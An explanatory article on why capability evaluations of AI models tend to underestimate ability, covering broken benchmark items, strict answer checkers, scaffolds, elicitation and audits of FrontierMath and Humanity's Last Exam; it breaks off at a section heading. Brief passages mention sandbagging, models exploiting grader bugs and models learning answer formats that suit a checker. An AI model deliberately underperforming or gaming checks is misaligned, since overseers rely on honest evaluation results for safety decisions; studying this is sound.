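# Why capability evaluations of AI models tend to underestimate true ability

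## What a capability score measures and how it can come out too low

A capability evaluation tests what an AI model can do. An evaluator gives the model a set of tasks, or items, checks each result, and reports the share the model completed. The items may be multiple-choice physics questions, software bugs to fix, or computer systems to break into under controlled conditions. A set of items that many groups use is called a benchmark, and developers usually publish benchmark scores with each new model.

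Jo and Wilson (2025) argue in *What Does Your Benchmark Really Measure* that a capability score, though often read as a direct measurement of ability, supports only an inference, which depends on an assumption about how ability turns into correct answers. A model can fail a task it is able to do because the answer key contains a mistake, the checking program rejects a right answer, a necessary tool is missing or the run stops too soon, yet people usually assume that a model that fails lacks the ability. Other errors raise scores, for instance when a model saw the questions during training.

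### One task from start to finish

CORE-Bench tests whether models can reproduce the results of published scientific papers. Suppose one of its items gives the model a paper's code and data and asks for the accuracy of the paper's method. The reference answer, the value the evaluation treats as correct, is 96.124991. A model capable of this work can still lose the point at any stage from the presentation of the item to the calculation of the total score.

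A capability score may come out too low because the test item itself is flawed. Some CORE-Bench tasks involved random processes whose results nobody could reproduce exactly, according to Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* (2026). Other items leave out something the grader requires. An audit of Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line work, showed how an item can ask for a script without saying where to save it, while the tests assume a particular location.

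Next the evaluator puts the item in a prompt, the text that the model reads, and chooses settings such as the temperature, which controls how random the model's choice of words is. These choices vary even for simple tests. *Why benchmarking is hard*, by Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs benchmarks independently, compares four public implementations of GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 multiple-choice questions. All four use different prompts, and their default temperatures range from 0 to 1. These differences had little effect on this test for a recent reasoning model, whose average scores ranged from 74% to 80%, which is within chance variation for so few questions.

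To run the paper's code, the model needs a scaffold, the software that gives it tools, memory and a loop in which to act. The scaffold has to let the model open files, install packages, start the program and read the error messages. If any of these functions is missing, the attempt fails at a step unrelated to the science. Epoch AI reports that changing only the scaffold moved results on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 programming problems, by up to 11% for OpenAI's GPT-5 and up to 15% for the Chinese model Kimi K2 Thinking.

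In Epoch AI's tests, some companies that host models returned empty or truncated responses, and others rejected requests because too many had arrived at once. An evaluator who counts these events as wrong answers attributes the hosting service's failure to the model. A run may also hit its token budget, the limit on how many tokens (short pieces of text) the model may read and write in one attempt. The model may also refuse the task or stop early.

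Suppose the model gets through all this and reports 96.12. A program must then extract the answer from the surrounding text, often by searching for a fixed pattern of characters, and it can miss an answphrased in an unexpected way. Next, the grader, which may be a program, another model or a person, marks the answer right or wrong. CORE-Bench's grader marked "96.12" wrong because it expected "96.124991…". Evaluators call a correct output that the grader marks wrong a false negative. Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.5 at first scored 42% on CORE-Bench. After researchers fixed several such faults and switched to a less restrictive scaffold, it scored 95%. Because they changed several things together, we can't tell from the increase how much any single fault had lowered the score.

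The last step, adding up the results, can magnify errors from the earlier ones. Some evaluations of agents (models that act through tools over many steps) count a task as done only if the agent succeeds on all five attempts. If the grader wrongly rejects one correct result in ten, independently each time, a flawless agent passes all five only 59% of the time. In *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) examined τ-Bench Airline, a benchmark in which agents serve simulated airline customers. They found that errors and ambiguities in the tasks had caused this stricter measure to understate performance by nearly 50%. They also note that most agent benchmarks report only pass or fail. A failure caused by an unstated file path therefore gets the same zero as one caused by a mistake in scientific reasoning.

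### Why a success tells more than a failure

Barnett and Thiergart (2024) argue in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* that a success sets a lower bound on a model's capability, but a failure sets no upper bound. A model that completes a task can do at least that much, while one that fails might succeed with more training, better tools or a new way of interacting with it. Their main example is CyberSecEval 2, a test of finding and exploiting security flaws. OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo initially exploited only 5% of buffer overflows, one class of flaw. With a new scaffold from the Naptime project, the same model exploited 71% on a single attempt and 100% when it could try several times.

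A model has not shown an ability if it found the answer online, exploited a bug in the grader or guessed correctly among four options. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) warns that even a legitimate pass on a single test does not establish a general capacity, nor does a failure prove the capacity absent. The warning rests on a distinction from cognitive science between competence, an underlying capacity, and performance, its expression on one occasion. For example, a child who can reason about other people's beliefs may still fail a test of that ability because she misunderstands the wording of the question.

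Failures still give some information about whether a model has an ability, and Kaur (2026) shows how to calculate how much in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*. The paper is about harmful outputs, but the arithmetic applies to any ability. Let q₁ be the probability that a test records a success for a model that has the ability, and q₀ the probability that it records one for a model that lacks it. One failure multiplies the odds that the model has the ability by (1 − q₁)/(1 − q₀).

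A failure is informative only to the extent that an able model would have passed under the same conditions. Suppose an observer starts out 50% confident that a model is able. If an able model would pass an item 90% of the time (q₁ = 0.9) and an unable one 10% of the time (q₀ = 0.1), one failure cuts the odds to a ninth and the observer's estimate to 10%. If the scaffold is so poor that an able model passes only 10% of the time and an unable one never does, the multiplier is 0.9, and one failure lowers the estimate only to about 47%. On an item that no output can pass, both probabilities are zero and the multiplier is exactly 1, so the estimate stays at 50% even after a thousand failures.

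### Ability relative to effort

*A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) summarises a philosophical account in which a system has a capability if it would reliably succeed when it "tried". For an AI model, the closest thing to trying hard is elicitation, which is the work people do to get a model to show its full ability through prompts, tools, scaffolds, repeated attempts or further training. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) observes that there will always be some way to improve a model's performance on a task, and leaves open how much elicitation is enough.

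"True ability" therefore has to be defined relative to a stated amount of effort. The Google DeepMind document aims for the score a model would reach with as much effort as a motivated bad actor would put in. METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, proposed a more practical check in its example evaluation protocol (2024), which is whether another team could rapidly and predictably improve the result. A score underestimates a model when it falls below what the chosen amount of effort would have produced. How much effort to choose depends partly on the threat being considered. Barnett and Thiergart note that for human misuse only the abilities that people can draw out matter, whereas an AI system acting on its own might use abilities that its evaluators never managed to elicit.

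Published research often omits how researchers elicited a model's performance. Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) argue in *Frontier Lag* that a capability claim without this information is a claim about only one testing configuration. In their audit of academic papers on AI performance, only 21.2% of full-text articles on reasoning models disclosed whether the researchers had turned on the reasoning mode.

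METR also tried to sort failures by how much they reveal. Its elicitation guidelines, which it published in March 2024 and which also appear on the website of ARC Evals, its former name, distinguish three kinds:

- Spurious failures have little to do with underlying ability, and a small fix that works across nearly all tasks would remove them. In one example, a bug in the agent's code cuts off part of the task instructions before the model reads them.
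- Real failures have no obvious fix. A model that reasons incorrectly about a tricky technical concept belongs here.
- Tradeoffs have an easy fix for one task that may do harm on another. An agent that checks every step with great care may run out of tokens before it finishes, yet on a different task the same care might be what it needs.

METR recommends that evaluators correct spurious failures before reporting a score. It described its recommendations as "somewhat informed and reasoned guesses only", and it had run no experiment to confirm that failures divide naturally into real and spurious ones. The boundary is also loose, because METR counts a failure as real if the missing scaffold would take a lot of labour to build. A failure counted as real in 2024 could therefore become a success once somebody builds the scaffold.

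A capability score can come out too low by accident, because of a faulty test item, a strict grader, weak software or an unhelpful habit from training. Sandbagging, in which a model deliberately underperforms to hide what it can do, is a separate problem. *What Lies Beyond Perception* (2026) argues that no test of behaviour alone can establish an upper limit on a model's capability unless the model cooperates.

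### The arithmetic of a low score

A simple formula shows how the faults combine:

S = (1 − b)[r p + f(1 − p)]

S is the reported score, and p is the model's success rate on sound items. A share b of the items is broken, and the grader marks every output on them as wrong. On sound items, the grader accepts a share r of correct answers and a share f of wrong ones.

Suppose a model solves 80% of sound items (p = 0.80) on a benchmark where 10% of items are broken (b = 0.10), and the grader accepts 90% of correct answers (r = 0.90) and no wrong ones (f = 0). The score is 0.90 × 0.90 × 0.80 = 0.648. If the benchmark has 1,000 items, 100 are broken. The model solves 720 of the other 900, and the grader accepts 648 of those solutions. The model got a sound item wrong in only 180 of the 352 failures. The other 172, nearly half, come from the test's 100 broken items and the 72 correct answers its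 grader rejected.

Under these conditions a perfect model would score 81%, and an observer might mistake that ceiling for a limit of the technology. Gaps between models also shrink, so two models ten points apart on sound items appear 8.1 points apart.

Wrong answers that the grader accepts raise the reported score, by an amount that depends on the model. To bring the score back up to 80% in this example, the grader would have to accept about 84% of wrong answers. For a weak model with p = 0.20, accepting about 5% would cancel the losses, because a weak model produces many more wrong answers. The formula also simplifies what a broken item is, since b should count only items that no one can pass. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* (2026) estimates that about 30% of the tasks in SWE-Bench Pro, a popular programming benchmark, are broken, but some of those don't belong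 in b because their tests are so lax that incomplete solutions pass.

Poor elicitation affects p, which is a success rate under particular conditions. When GPT-4 Turbo went from 5% to 71%, p changed, and fixing the items or the grader would not have revealed it. Conditions do not always lower p. Jo and Wilson tested seven small open models on eight language tasks and compared each benchmark's original wording with reworded versions. The original wording gave a systematically different result in 38 of the 56 model-task combinations, by as much as 15 percentage points and in no consistent direction. They define true performance as the average over wordings, and by that standard the score from a single wording may be too high or too low. But a persistent user keeps whichever wording works, so an arbitrary wording will tend to give a lower score than that user obtains.

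### Decisions that rest on the score

Developers and governments act on capability scores. OpenAI uses them in deployment and safety decisions, including those under its Preparedness Framework, its policy for managing severe risks. According to Barnett and Thiergart, many safety cases (structured arguments that a system is safe) rely on the premise that a model that does not show a capability in testing probably cannot cause harm with it. The European Union's code of practice for AI requires signatories to use elicitation methods that minimise under-elicitation and match the capabilities of likely misusers, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025).

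In the United States, Executive Order 14409 of June 2026 set up a classified benchmark of models' cyber capabilities. The government uses the results to decide which models to ask participating developers to hand over for up to 30 days before trusted partners receive them. It would not ask for a model that scored too low. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the director of the National Security Agency both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, and that no outside experts can catch errors.

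A modest error could change such a decision under METR's 2024 protocol. The protocol sorts tasks into seven levels by how long they take a person, adds up the model's success rates across the levels to get L, and converts this sum into a time horizon of 4^L minutes, which roughly indicates how long a task the model can handle. As a very conservative bound, METR suggested that a model with a horizon under one hour was unlikely to pose a substantial risk of catastrophe. One of METR's illustrative models has success rates that sum to 3.34, for a horizon of 1.7 hours. If 10% of the items at every level were broken and the grader rejected 10% of correct answers, as in the example above, the sum would fall to about 2.7 and the horizon to roughly 43 minutes, below METR's one-hour line.

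## Questions that cannot be answered correctly

The calculations above assumed that 10% of a test's items were broken, but reviewers have found a larger share in two well-known hard tests, FrontierMath and Humanity's Last Exam. FrontierMath consists of several hundred mathematics problems, nearly all of which Epoch AI keeps private. Humanity's Last Exam has 2,500 questions from mathematics, the sciences and the humanities. The Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, which created it, wanted questions that the best models of the time could not answer. Both tests compare only a model's final answer with a reference answer.

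### Four faults, and what a perfect solver would score

Some questions contradict themselves. One chemistry question in Humanity's Last Exam concerns three protein molecules and the lipids (fatty molecules) bound to them. *HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that the question relied on wrong molecular masses, so no solution could satisfy all its numbers. With the right masses, three proteins and three lipids weigh 101,553 daltons together, and each lipid weighs 1,501 daltons, which fits the lipid cardiolipin. A perfect solver given the original version would report that the numbers are inconsistent and score zero. It could earn the point only by guessing what the author meant to ask.

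Other questions leave out something the solver needs. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues, 2026) reviewed physics questions from the same exam. Three were set in invented universes whose rules were described too loosely to determine a single answer. A perfect solver could work out which answers were possible but would have to guess the missing rule. If four versions of the rule were equally plausible, it would score 25% on average.

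A question can also look complete to a specialist and still have several defensible answers. One physics question requires Basquin's law, which relates the load on a material to the number of load cycles it survives. To calculate an answer, the solver has to choose a maximum number of cycles. The reference answer assumes 10 million, but Yeadon and colleagues point out that 1 million is an equally standard choice. A perfect solver that chose between the two at random would score 50% on average, and one that always chose 1 million would score zero.

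Finally, a sound question may have a wrong reference answer. Zhai and colleagues describe a computer science question about speculative decoding, in which one model drafts text and a second model accepts or rejects each piece. The question was what share of the draft would be accepted, on average, if the same model did both jobs. The chance of acceptance is the smaller of 1 and the ratio of the two models' probabilities for that piece. With identical models the ratio is 1, so the answer is exactly 1. The reference answer was "less than 1", because its writer had taken into account tiny numerical differences that occur on real hardware. In a medical question, the reference answer placed the cause of a complete paralysis of the oculomotor nerve, which moves the eye, in the wrong part of the brainstem.

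When a question's reference answer is wrong, a perfect solver always scores zero, while a solver that repeats the author's mistake gets full marks. Such questions can therefore produce both false positives and false negatives, though false negatives are more common for a strong model.

### The FrontierMath revision

FrontierMath has four tiers of difficulty, and Tier 4 is research-level mathematics. A typical problem takes a specialist several hours, and the hardest take days. At the original release, Epoch AI estimated that 7% of the problems were faulty, counting fatal ambiguities in the question as well as mistakes in the answer key or the checking program. *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today’s models* (Epoch AI, 2025) reports known, uncorrected errors in only 2% of the problems as of October 2025.

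A later review with the help of AI models found far more errors. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* page carried a notice on 11 May 2026 that the review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems, and that Epoch AI believed most of the flags were valid. After human reviewers had finished checking, Epoch AI released a second version on 12 June that addressed errors in 42% of the problems, six times the original estimate. It had corrected 135 problems and removed 12, which left 338, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*.

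The low estimates had already influenced Epoch AI's conclusion about what models could do. In October 2025 it pooled 127 runs of various models on Tiers 1 to 3 and found that the models had solved 165 of the 290 private problems, or 57%, at least once. It guessed that the same models would not pass 70% even with endless repetition. It attributed 10 percentage points of the remaining 30% to possible errors and concluded that about 20% of the benchmark was probably out of reach.

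The revision changed or removed 128 of the 300 problems in those tiers, or 43%. So about 57% had been sound, which matches the 57% that models had solved. The match is partly coincidence, because a model can sometimes earn credit on a faulty problem by repeating the author's mistake or guessing the intended meaning. Still, many of the problems that seemed too hard may have been faulty.

The same adjustment affects individual scores. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro scored 50% on Tiers 1 to 3 of the old version. If the model earned no credit on the faulty problems, the highest score it could have reached was about 57%, and its 50% would mean that it solved about 87% of the sound problems. That 87% is an upper limit, because any credit the model earned on faulty problems would lower it.

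Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported that model rankings on the second version were similar but that scores were "higher across the board". Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored highest, with 87% on Tiers 1 to 3 and 88% on Tier 4. Fable 5 was a new model, so its scores do not show how much the corrections raised scores. Measuring that requires testing the same model on both versions.

Three such comparisons are possible for Tier 4, using figures from different sources. GPT-5 Pro's old score is from Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*, which reports several models' results. Its new score is from LLM Reference's *FrontierMath Tier 4*, a page that copies Epoch AI's data and also lists an old score for GPT-5.5 Pro without recording who ran the test. The other figures are from Digital Applied's *FrontierMath v2* (2026), a consultancy's article that relies partly on a secondary leaderboard. The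 counts in the table are calculated from the percentages.

| Model | Old Tier 4 score | New Tier 4 score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Pro | 13% (6 of 48) | 19.5% (8 of 41) |
| GPT-5.5 | about 35% (17 of 48) | 72.5% (29 of 40) |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | 39.6% (19 of 48) | 78% (32 of 41) |

Digital Applied attributes GPT-5.5's near-doubling mostly to the corrected problems, but the corrections cannot account for all of these gains. Epoch AI corrected only 12 Tier 4 problems. Even if GPT-5.5 Pro had failed all 12 before, solved all 12 afterwards, and lost no earlier successes when Epoch AI removed seven problems, it would have solved 31 problems, one fewer than it did. GPT-5.5 would also have needed to gain on every corrected problem to reach its new score. That is unlikely, so something else probably helped, such as different settings, a larger token budget or luck. The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces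 GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems* puts GPT-5.5 at about 75% on the new Tier 4, which suggests that repeated runs differ by a few points.

GPT-5 Pro gained much less. Its score rose partly because removing problems cut the total from 48 to 41, so the same number of successes made up a larger share, and partly because of a correction Epoch AI had made months earlier. In January 2026, Epoch AI's staff tested GPT-5.2 Pro by hand and noticed faults in two Tier 4 problems. Because of these faults, GPT-5.2 Pro had wrongly been denied credit on both problems and GPT-5 Pro on one, according to Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4*.

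The changelog in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* shows that the two faults needed different repairs. In one problem the grader was faulty, so Epoch AI regraded the models' old answers, and five model configurations gained a point. In the other, the question itself was wrong, so the old answers couldn't show whether the models could solve the intended problem. Epoch AI had to run the corrected version on every model that had scored above 10%, and only two solved it. So we can't assume that a model would have passed every question on which a fault denied it credit.

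By late September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol had scored 100% on the private Tier 4 problems, according to LLM Reference. A perfect score is good evidence that every question in the revised tier can be answered correctly. To score 100% on the old version, a model would also have had to match the faulty reference answers.

### The audits of Humanity's Last Exam

In *HLE-Verified*, from February 2026, Zhai and colleagues checked all 2,500 questions of Humanity's Last Exam. They had subject experts judge each question, its reference answer and its written solution, and had several strong models attempt it eight times. In-house experts then weighed this evidence and accepted 668 questions unchanged. For questions that looked repairable, two independent teams proposed corrections and the in-house experts chose the final version, which produced 1,143 revised questions.

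That left 689 questions that the reviewers could neither confirm nor repair with confidence. Some depended on unusual assumptions or on knowledge the reviewers lacked, and the experts disagreed on others. Questions in the uncertain group are therefore not necessarily wrong.

For some of the 1,143 revised questions, the reviewers corrected only the written solution, which does not affect a model's score. Zhai and colleagues do not say how many, but their results allow a rough estimate. GPT-5.2 gained 38 points on items whose question or answer changed and 10 points on the whole exam. If its score on the other items stayed the same, the changed items make up about 26% of the exam, or some 650 of 2,500 questions. That leaves nearly 500 revisions, a little over 40%, that changed only the written solution. The estimate is rough partly because the comparison covers only questions without images.

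Zhai and colleagues tested eight models and reported average gains of 7 to 10 percentage points on the whole exam and 30 to 40 points on items with a faulty question or answer. Of the seven models in their detailed results, Gemini 3 Pro gained the least overall, from 40.4% to 48.2%, and DeepSeek-V3.2 gained the most, from 24.9% to 36.4%. On the faulty items alone, GPT-5.2 rose from 14% to 52%. The faults had also made models look overconfident, because right answers given with high confidence were marked wrong. On the same items, GPT-5.2's calibration error, which measures the mismatch between confidence and correctness, fell from 63 to 28.

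Zhai and colleagues all work for Alibaba, which develops the Qwen models, and two Qwen models were among the eight. Outside experts recruited through two independent suppliers did much of the checking, and the results show no obvious bias towards Qwen, since Qwen3-Max-Thinking gained 8.2 points, near the middle of the range. The use of models in the audit is a more serious concern. Failure by many strong models could prompt the experts to recheck a question, but they were less likely to notice a wrong reference answer that matched the models' answers. The software that drafted repairs also had access to earlier model answers. Both practices favour corrections that raise scores. Human experts made the final decisions, which limits the problem but doesn't remove it.

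In a September 2026 study of how well models find errors in reasoning, Yeadon and colleagues, physicists from outside the industry and mostly at Durham University, examined 99 physics questions from the exam. They found that 16 of the reference answers were wrong or physically impossible. They had already left out questions with images, multiple-choice questions and questions that only tested recall, so the rate may not hold for the exam's physics questions in general.

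The final set had 79 questions, 14 of which had corrected reference answers. Under the original answers, a physicist who answered every question correctly would have scored at most 65 out of 79, or 82%. The three models tested, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, reached the correct answer in 65% of their attempts.

FutureHouse, a research organisation that builds AI tools for science, had published an earlier audit in July 2025, titled *About 30% of Humanity's Last Exam chemistry/biology answers are likely wrong*. FutureHouse used an AI agent to search the scientific literature for evidence on the exam's text-only chemistry and biology questions, and human experts checked a sample. For 29% of the questions, the audit found published evidence that directly contradicted the reference answer. One question asked for the rarest noble gas on Earth in 2002, and the expected answer was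 oganesson. Physicists have made only a few atoms of oganesson, each of which lasted less than a thousandth of a second, and theorists predict that it would be a solid at room temperature.

A contradiction in the literature is weaker evidence than a proof of error, because published papers can be wrong too. The exam's makers ordered their own review of biology, chemistry and health questions and found that experts disagreed with about 18% of the answers. These audits define errors differently and cover different subjects, so their percentages are not directly comparable, but even the lower ones are well above the 10% in the earlier examples.

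### Why hard tests collect errors

Difficult questions are hard to check. Few people can check the answer to a problem that takes a specialist days to solve, and the person who wrote it may be the only one who has worked through it. According to FutureHouse, reviewers for Humanity's Last Exam did not have to verify an answer fully if doing so would take more than five minutes.

Selecting hard questions by keeping only those that current models fail increases the share with wrong reference answers. Suppose a test's makers receive 10,000 questions, of which 500, or 5%, have a wrong reference answer. The models solve 80% of the other 9,500, so the makers discard 7,600 of them and keep 1,900. They also keep all 500 questions with a wrong reference answer, because a model that answers one of these correctly appears to have failed. The finished test has 2,400 questions, and about 21% of them have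 a wrong reference answer.

In general, if a share e of submissions has a wrong key and models solve a share s of the sound ones, the share of wrong keys in the finished test is

e / [e + (1 − e)(1 − s)]

The share of faulty questions in the finished test rises as models get better at the sound ones. If the models in the example solved 95% of the sound questions instead of 80%, just over half of the questions in the finished test would be faulty. The formula slightly overstates this share, because models sometimes make the same mistake as the question writer, and the filter then removes the faulty question.

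*Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan et al., 2025) used a filter of this kind. Contributors' questions first went to several leading models, and a question with an exact answer moved on only if every model failed it. For multiple-choice questions, the filter allowed for a lucky guess. Contributors made more than 70,000 submission attempts, and about 13,000 questions survived. At that survival rate, a wrong answer key in 3% of attempts would have made about 16% of the surviving questions wrong. This estimate is rough because contributors often tried several versions of one question.

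Unlike in the worked example, the exam's surviving questions then went through human review, which caught some of the errors. The makers later estimated that experts disagreed with 15.4% of the public questions, so many errors got past the reviewers.

If an ordinary question got through the filter because its key was wrong, it should be easier than its neighbours once repaired. The results in *HLE-Verified* fit this prediction. After reviewers repaired the faulty questions and answers, all seven listed models scored higher on the repaired items than on the exam as a whole. GPT-5.2 answered 52% of the repaired items correctly, against 43% overall, and DeepSeek-V3.2 answered 47%, against 36%. The reviewers used model answers in the repairs, which could also have produced some of this difference.

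A maker of hard tests can't throw out every question on which models agree with one another but disagree with the reference answer, because some good questions lead models to the same wrong answer. One FrontierMath author told Epoch AI that he thinks models fail his Tier 4 problem because they make a plausible assumption without trying to prove it. He had to attempt the proof in his own research, and learned that the truth was subtler. From the scores alone, his problem would look the same as one with a wrong reference answer.

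### The dispute over "The Illusion of Thinking"

In June 2025, Apple researchers published *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025), which examined whether reasoning models really reason. These models write out long chains of thought before answering. The researchers tested models such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 on four kinds of puzzle that become harder as pieces are added. Beyond a certain size, the models' accuracy fell to zero. As they approached that point, the models also began to write shorter chains of thought, even though they had tokens left. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that the models had a fundamental limit. The paper drew wide attention, and many readers took its results as proof that the models could not reason.

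Some of the zeros came from puzzles that had no solution. In the river-crossing puzzle, several pairs, each an actor and an agent, have to cross a river in a small boat. No actor may be with another actor's agent unless their own agent is also present. The experimenters used a boat with three seats for the larger puzzles. Mathematicians have long known that three seats are enough for up to five pairs, but not for six or more. A model that recognised that a puzzle was impossible and said so would have scored zero.

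Alex Lawsen, a researcher at the funder Open Philanthropy, pointed this out within days in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), which lists Anthropic's Claude Opus as its first author. The reply also objected to the Tower of Hanoi test, a puzzle about moving a stack of discs between three pegs, one disc at a time, without ever placing a larger disc on a smaller one. The shortest solution for N discs takes 2^N − 1 moves, and the models had to write out every one. Fifteen discs need 32,767 moves. At about ten tokens per move, that answer takes more than 300,000 tokens, several times the experiment's limit of 64,000. When Lawsen instead asked models for a short program that would print the fifteen-disc solution, they wrote correct ones.

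The reply also had faults, and Lawsen later wrote that it had begun as a joke. It estimated that the token count would grow with the square of the number of moves, but the length of a list grows only in proportion to the number of moves. At an estimated ten tokens per move, a list for twelve discs takes about 41,000 tokens, which fits within the output limit, though the model's reasoning has to fit within it too. The limit therefore explains the scores of zero on the largest puzzles, but not why the models began to fail at around eight discs, which need only 255 moves.

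The impossible crossings don't explain all the failures either. Claude 3.7 Sonnet already failed with three pairs and a two-seat boat, a puzzle that can be solved in 11 moves.

*Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (Dellibarda Varela et al., 2025) repeated parts of the experiment. Given only solvable river crossings, models solved cases with more than 100 pairs. On the Tower of Hanoi, working in smaller steps eased the output limit, but the models still had trouble at around eight discs.

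So part of the original finding held up. The models of early 2025 could not reliably write out every step of a long mechanical procedure, and Shojaee and colleagues had found that supplying the correct method did not help much. But a constant error rate per move can make scores collapse suddenly, without any sudden limit on reasoning. Suppose a model gets each move right 99% of the time, whatever the size of the puzzle, and the grader accepts only a perfect list. It would solve the five-disc puzzle, which takes 31 moves, 73% of the time, the eight-disc puzzle 8% of the time, and the ten-disc puzzle about 0.003% of the time.

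## Answer checkers that mark correct answers wrong

A grader can fail to recognise a model's correct answer even when the question is sound and the reference answer is right. Tests with short answers usually use a rule-based checker, a program that compares answers by fixed rules. It finds the final answer in the model's output, converts it and the reference answer to a standard form (normalisation), and tests whether the two are equal. Each of these steps can cause the checker to mark a correct answer wrong.

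### Finding, converting and comparing an answer

Hugging Face, a company that hosts open AI models, ran a public ranking called the Open LLM Leaderboard. One of its tests, MATH-Hard, has 1,324 difficult school and university problems. Until February 2025, a model had to put its answer between the phrases "Final answer is" and "I hope it is correct". Hugging Face's *Fixing Open LLM Leaderboard with Math-Verify* (2025) lists correct outputs that the checker missed. The checker found no answer in an output that ended with "So it's 1/9" or in one that put the answer, 5, in a box, a common way to mark a final result in mathematics.

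Multiple-choice tests have the same problem. Suppose the reference answer is C, and the model writes out the text of option C without its letter. A program that looks for a single capital letter finds nothing, or picks up the "A" at the start of a sentence and records the wrong option.

The leaderboard's checker also failed to convert some answers correctly. It could not parse matrices, intervals or "100%". When a model gave the equation 2x + 4y + z − 19 = 0, the checker kept only the 0.

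A conversion fault also distorted scores on DROP, a test in which models read a passage and then sort or count facts from it. Hugging Face's *Open LLM Leaderboard*, an earlier post about that test, traces one example in which the right answer was 10 and the model wrote "10", two line breaks and the beginning of another passage. The checker split text at spaces but not at line breaks, so it treated "10" and the next word as a single item. When it converted numbers to decimals, the reference answer became "10.0", but the model's item did not count as a number and stayed unchanged. The checker then removed the line breaks, compared "10" with "10.0" and found no match.

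The DROP software also cut off each output at the first full stop. An answer of 12.25 was therefore cut to 12, and none of the five models examined more closely got any decimal answer right. Some better models copied the layout of the examples in their prompt and went on to write another question, and the checker took off points for the extra words. Most models on the leaderboard scored below 10 out of 100. Hugging Face calculated that it would have to rerun more than half of the examples to get correct scores, and removed the test instead.

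In the last step, the checker has to recognise when two different expressions mean the same thing. A checker that only compares characters rejects 0.5 when the reference answer is 1/2. *TinyV* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives many examples of equivalent answers that a widely used checker failed to match. In one, the reference answer was the interval (−∞, −5) and the model wrote k < −5. In others, the model wrote 18.8 without the degree sign, or listed the right four pairs of numbers in a different order, although the order didn't matter.

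More lenient rules can let wrong answers through. A checker that accepts 0.333333 for 1/3 needs a tolerance, a limit on how far two numbers may differ and still count as equal. *Where the Verifier Fails* (Xin, 2026) tested a checker whose tolerance was 0.01% of the reference answer. It correctly rejected 1,001 when the answer was 1,000 but accepted 10,001 when the answer was 10,000.

### How often rule-based checkers err

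A checker's precision is the share of the answers it accepts that are correct. Its recall, r in the formula from the first section, is the share of correct answers that it accepts. If a model gives 100 correct and 50 wrong answers, and the checker accepts 90 of the correct ones and none of the wrong ones, its precision is 100% and its recall is 90%.

*From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) measured the precision and recall of three popular checkers. The answers came from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, an open reasoning model, working on problems from four mathematics collections. Precision was at least 0.99 in every case. Average recall was 0.86 for the simplest checker, which mostly matches characters, and 0.92 and 0.93 for the two that can interpret mathematical notation.

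On questions from other fields, such as physics and finance, recall fell to between 0.35 and 0.58, so the worst of the three checkers rejected nearly two out of three correct answers. Precision stayed at 0.98 or above. Huang and colleagues used OpenAI's GPT-4o to decide which answers were actually correct, and its verdicts closely matched those of two human annotators on a sample of 1,000 answers.

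Xu and colleagues had a smaller DeepSeek model answer each of some 250,000 mathematics problems four times, and collected 226,000 answers that a checker had rejected. Two language models reviewed these and agreed that 87,000, or 38.5%, were correct. The paper's summary wrongly describes the 38.5% as a share of all the model's responses, which makes the checker look much worse. The model gave about a million answers, so the checker probably accepted somewhat under 774,000. If nearly all of those were correct, its recall was about 90%, in line with what Huang and colleagues found.

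The figure of 87,000 also depends on what counts as correct. A manual review of 200 of these answers found only one mistake, but Xu and colleagues counted some rounded answers as correct, such as 1.3% for 1.27%. A strict examiner might reject that answer if the question asked for two decimal places.

Both studies were meant to improve reinforcement learning, in which a developer rewards a model for each answer that a checker accepts. A false negative withholds the reward for a correct answer. The error rates apply fairly directly to evaluation, because evaluators use the same kinds of checker and the researchers measured these rates on fixed sets of answers, much as they would in an evaluation. The exact numbers may differ in evaluations, since the questions came from training datasets and the models were small by current standards.

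Xu and colleagues found that models trained with more accurate rewards scored 2.6 to 2.8 points higher on average across four tests. Because this is a gain in ability, it does not show how far a faulty checker lowers the score of a finished model. Training can also teach a model to write answers that suit a particular checker. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, describes models that learned to put their answers in a box because the checker looked for one. A model with that habit will do well with a similar checker and may do badly with one that requires a different format.

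Xin rewrote 4,990 reference answers in ways that could not change their meaning, for example by adding a full stop. Any rejection was therefore a false negative, and nobody had to decide which answers were correct. The four checker configurations accepted 53.8%, 79.9%, 87.3% and 95.2% of the rewrites that they were supposed to handle. In the configuration that accepted 79.9%, spaces, line breaks and punctuation caused 93% of the failures. It accepted 1/2 in mathematical notation but rejected the same fraction followed by a full stop. The failures of the configuration that accepted 87.3% were all crashes or similar errors, not rejections.

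These percentages are not estimates of recall on real tests, because models don't produce the rewrites in the same proportions as Xin did. For example, a checker that rejects correct answers for ending with a full stop doesn't lower the score of a model that never ends its answers with one.

### Why hard questions and strong models lose most

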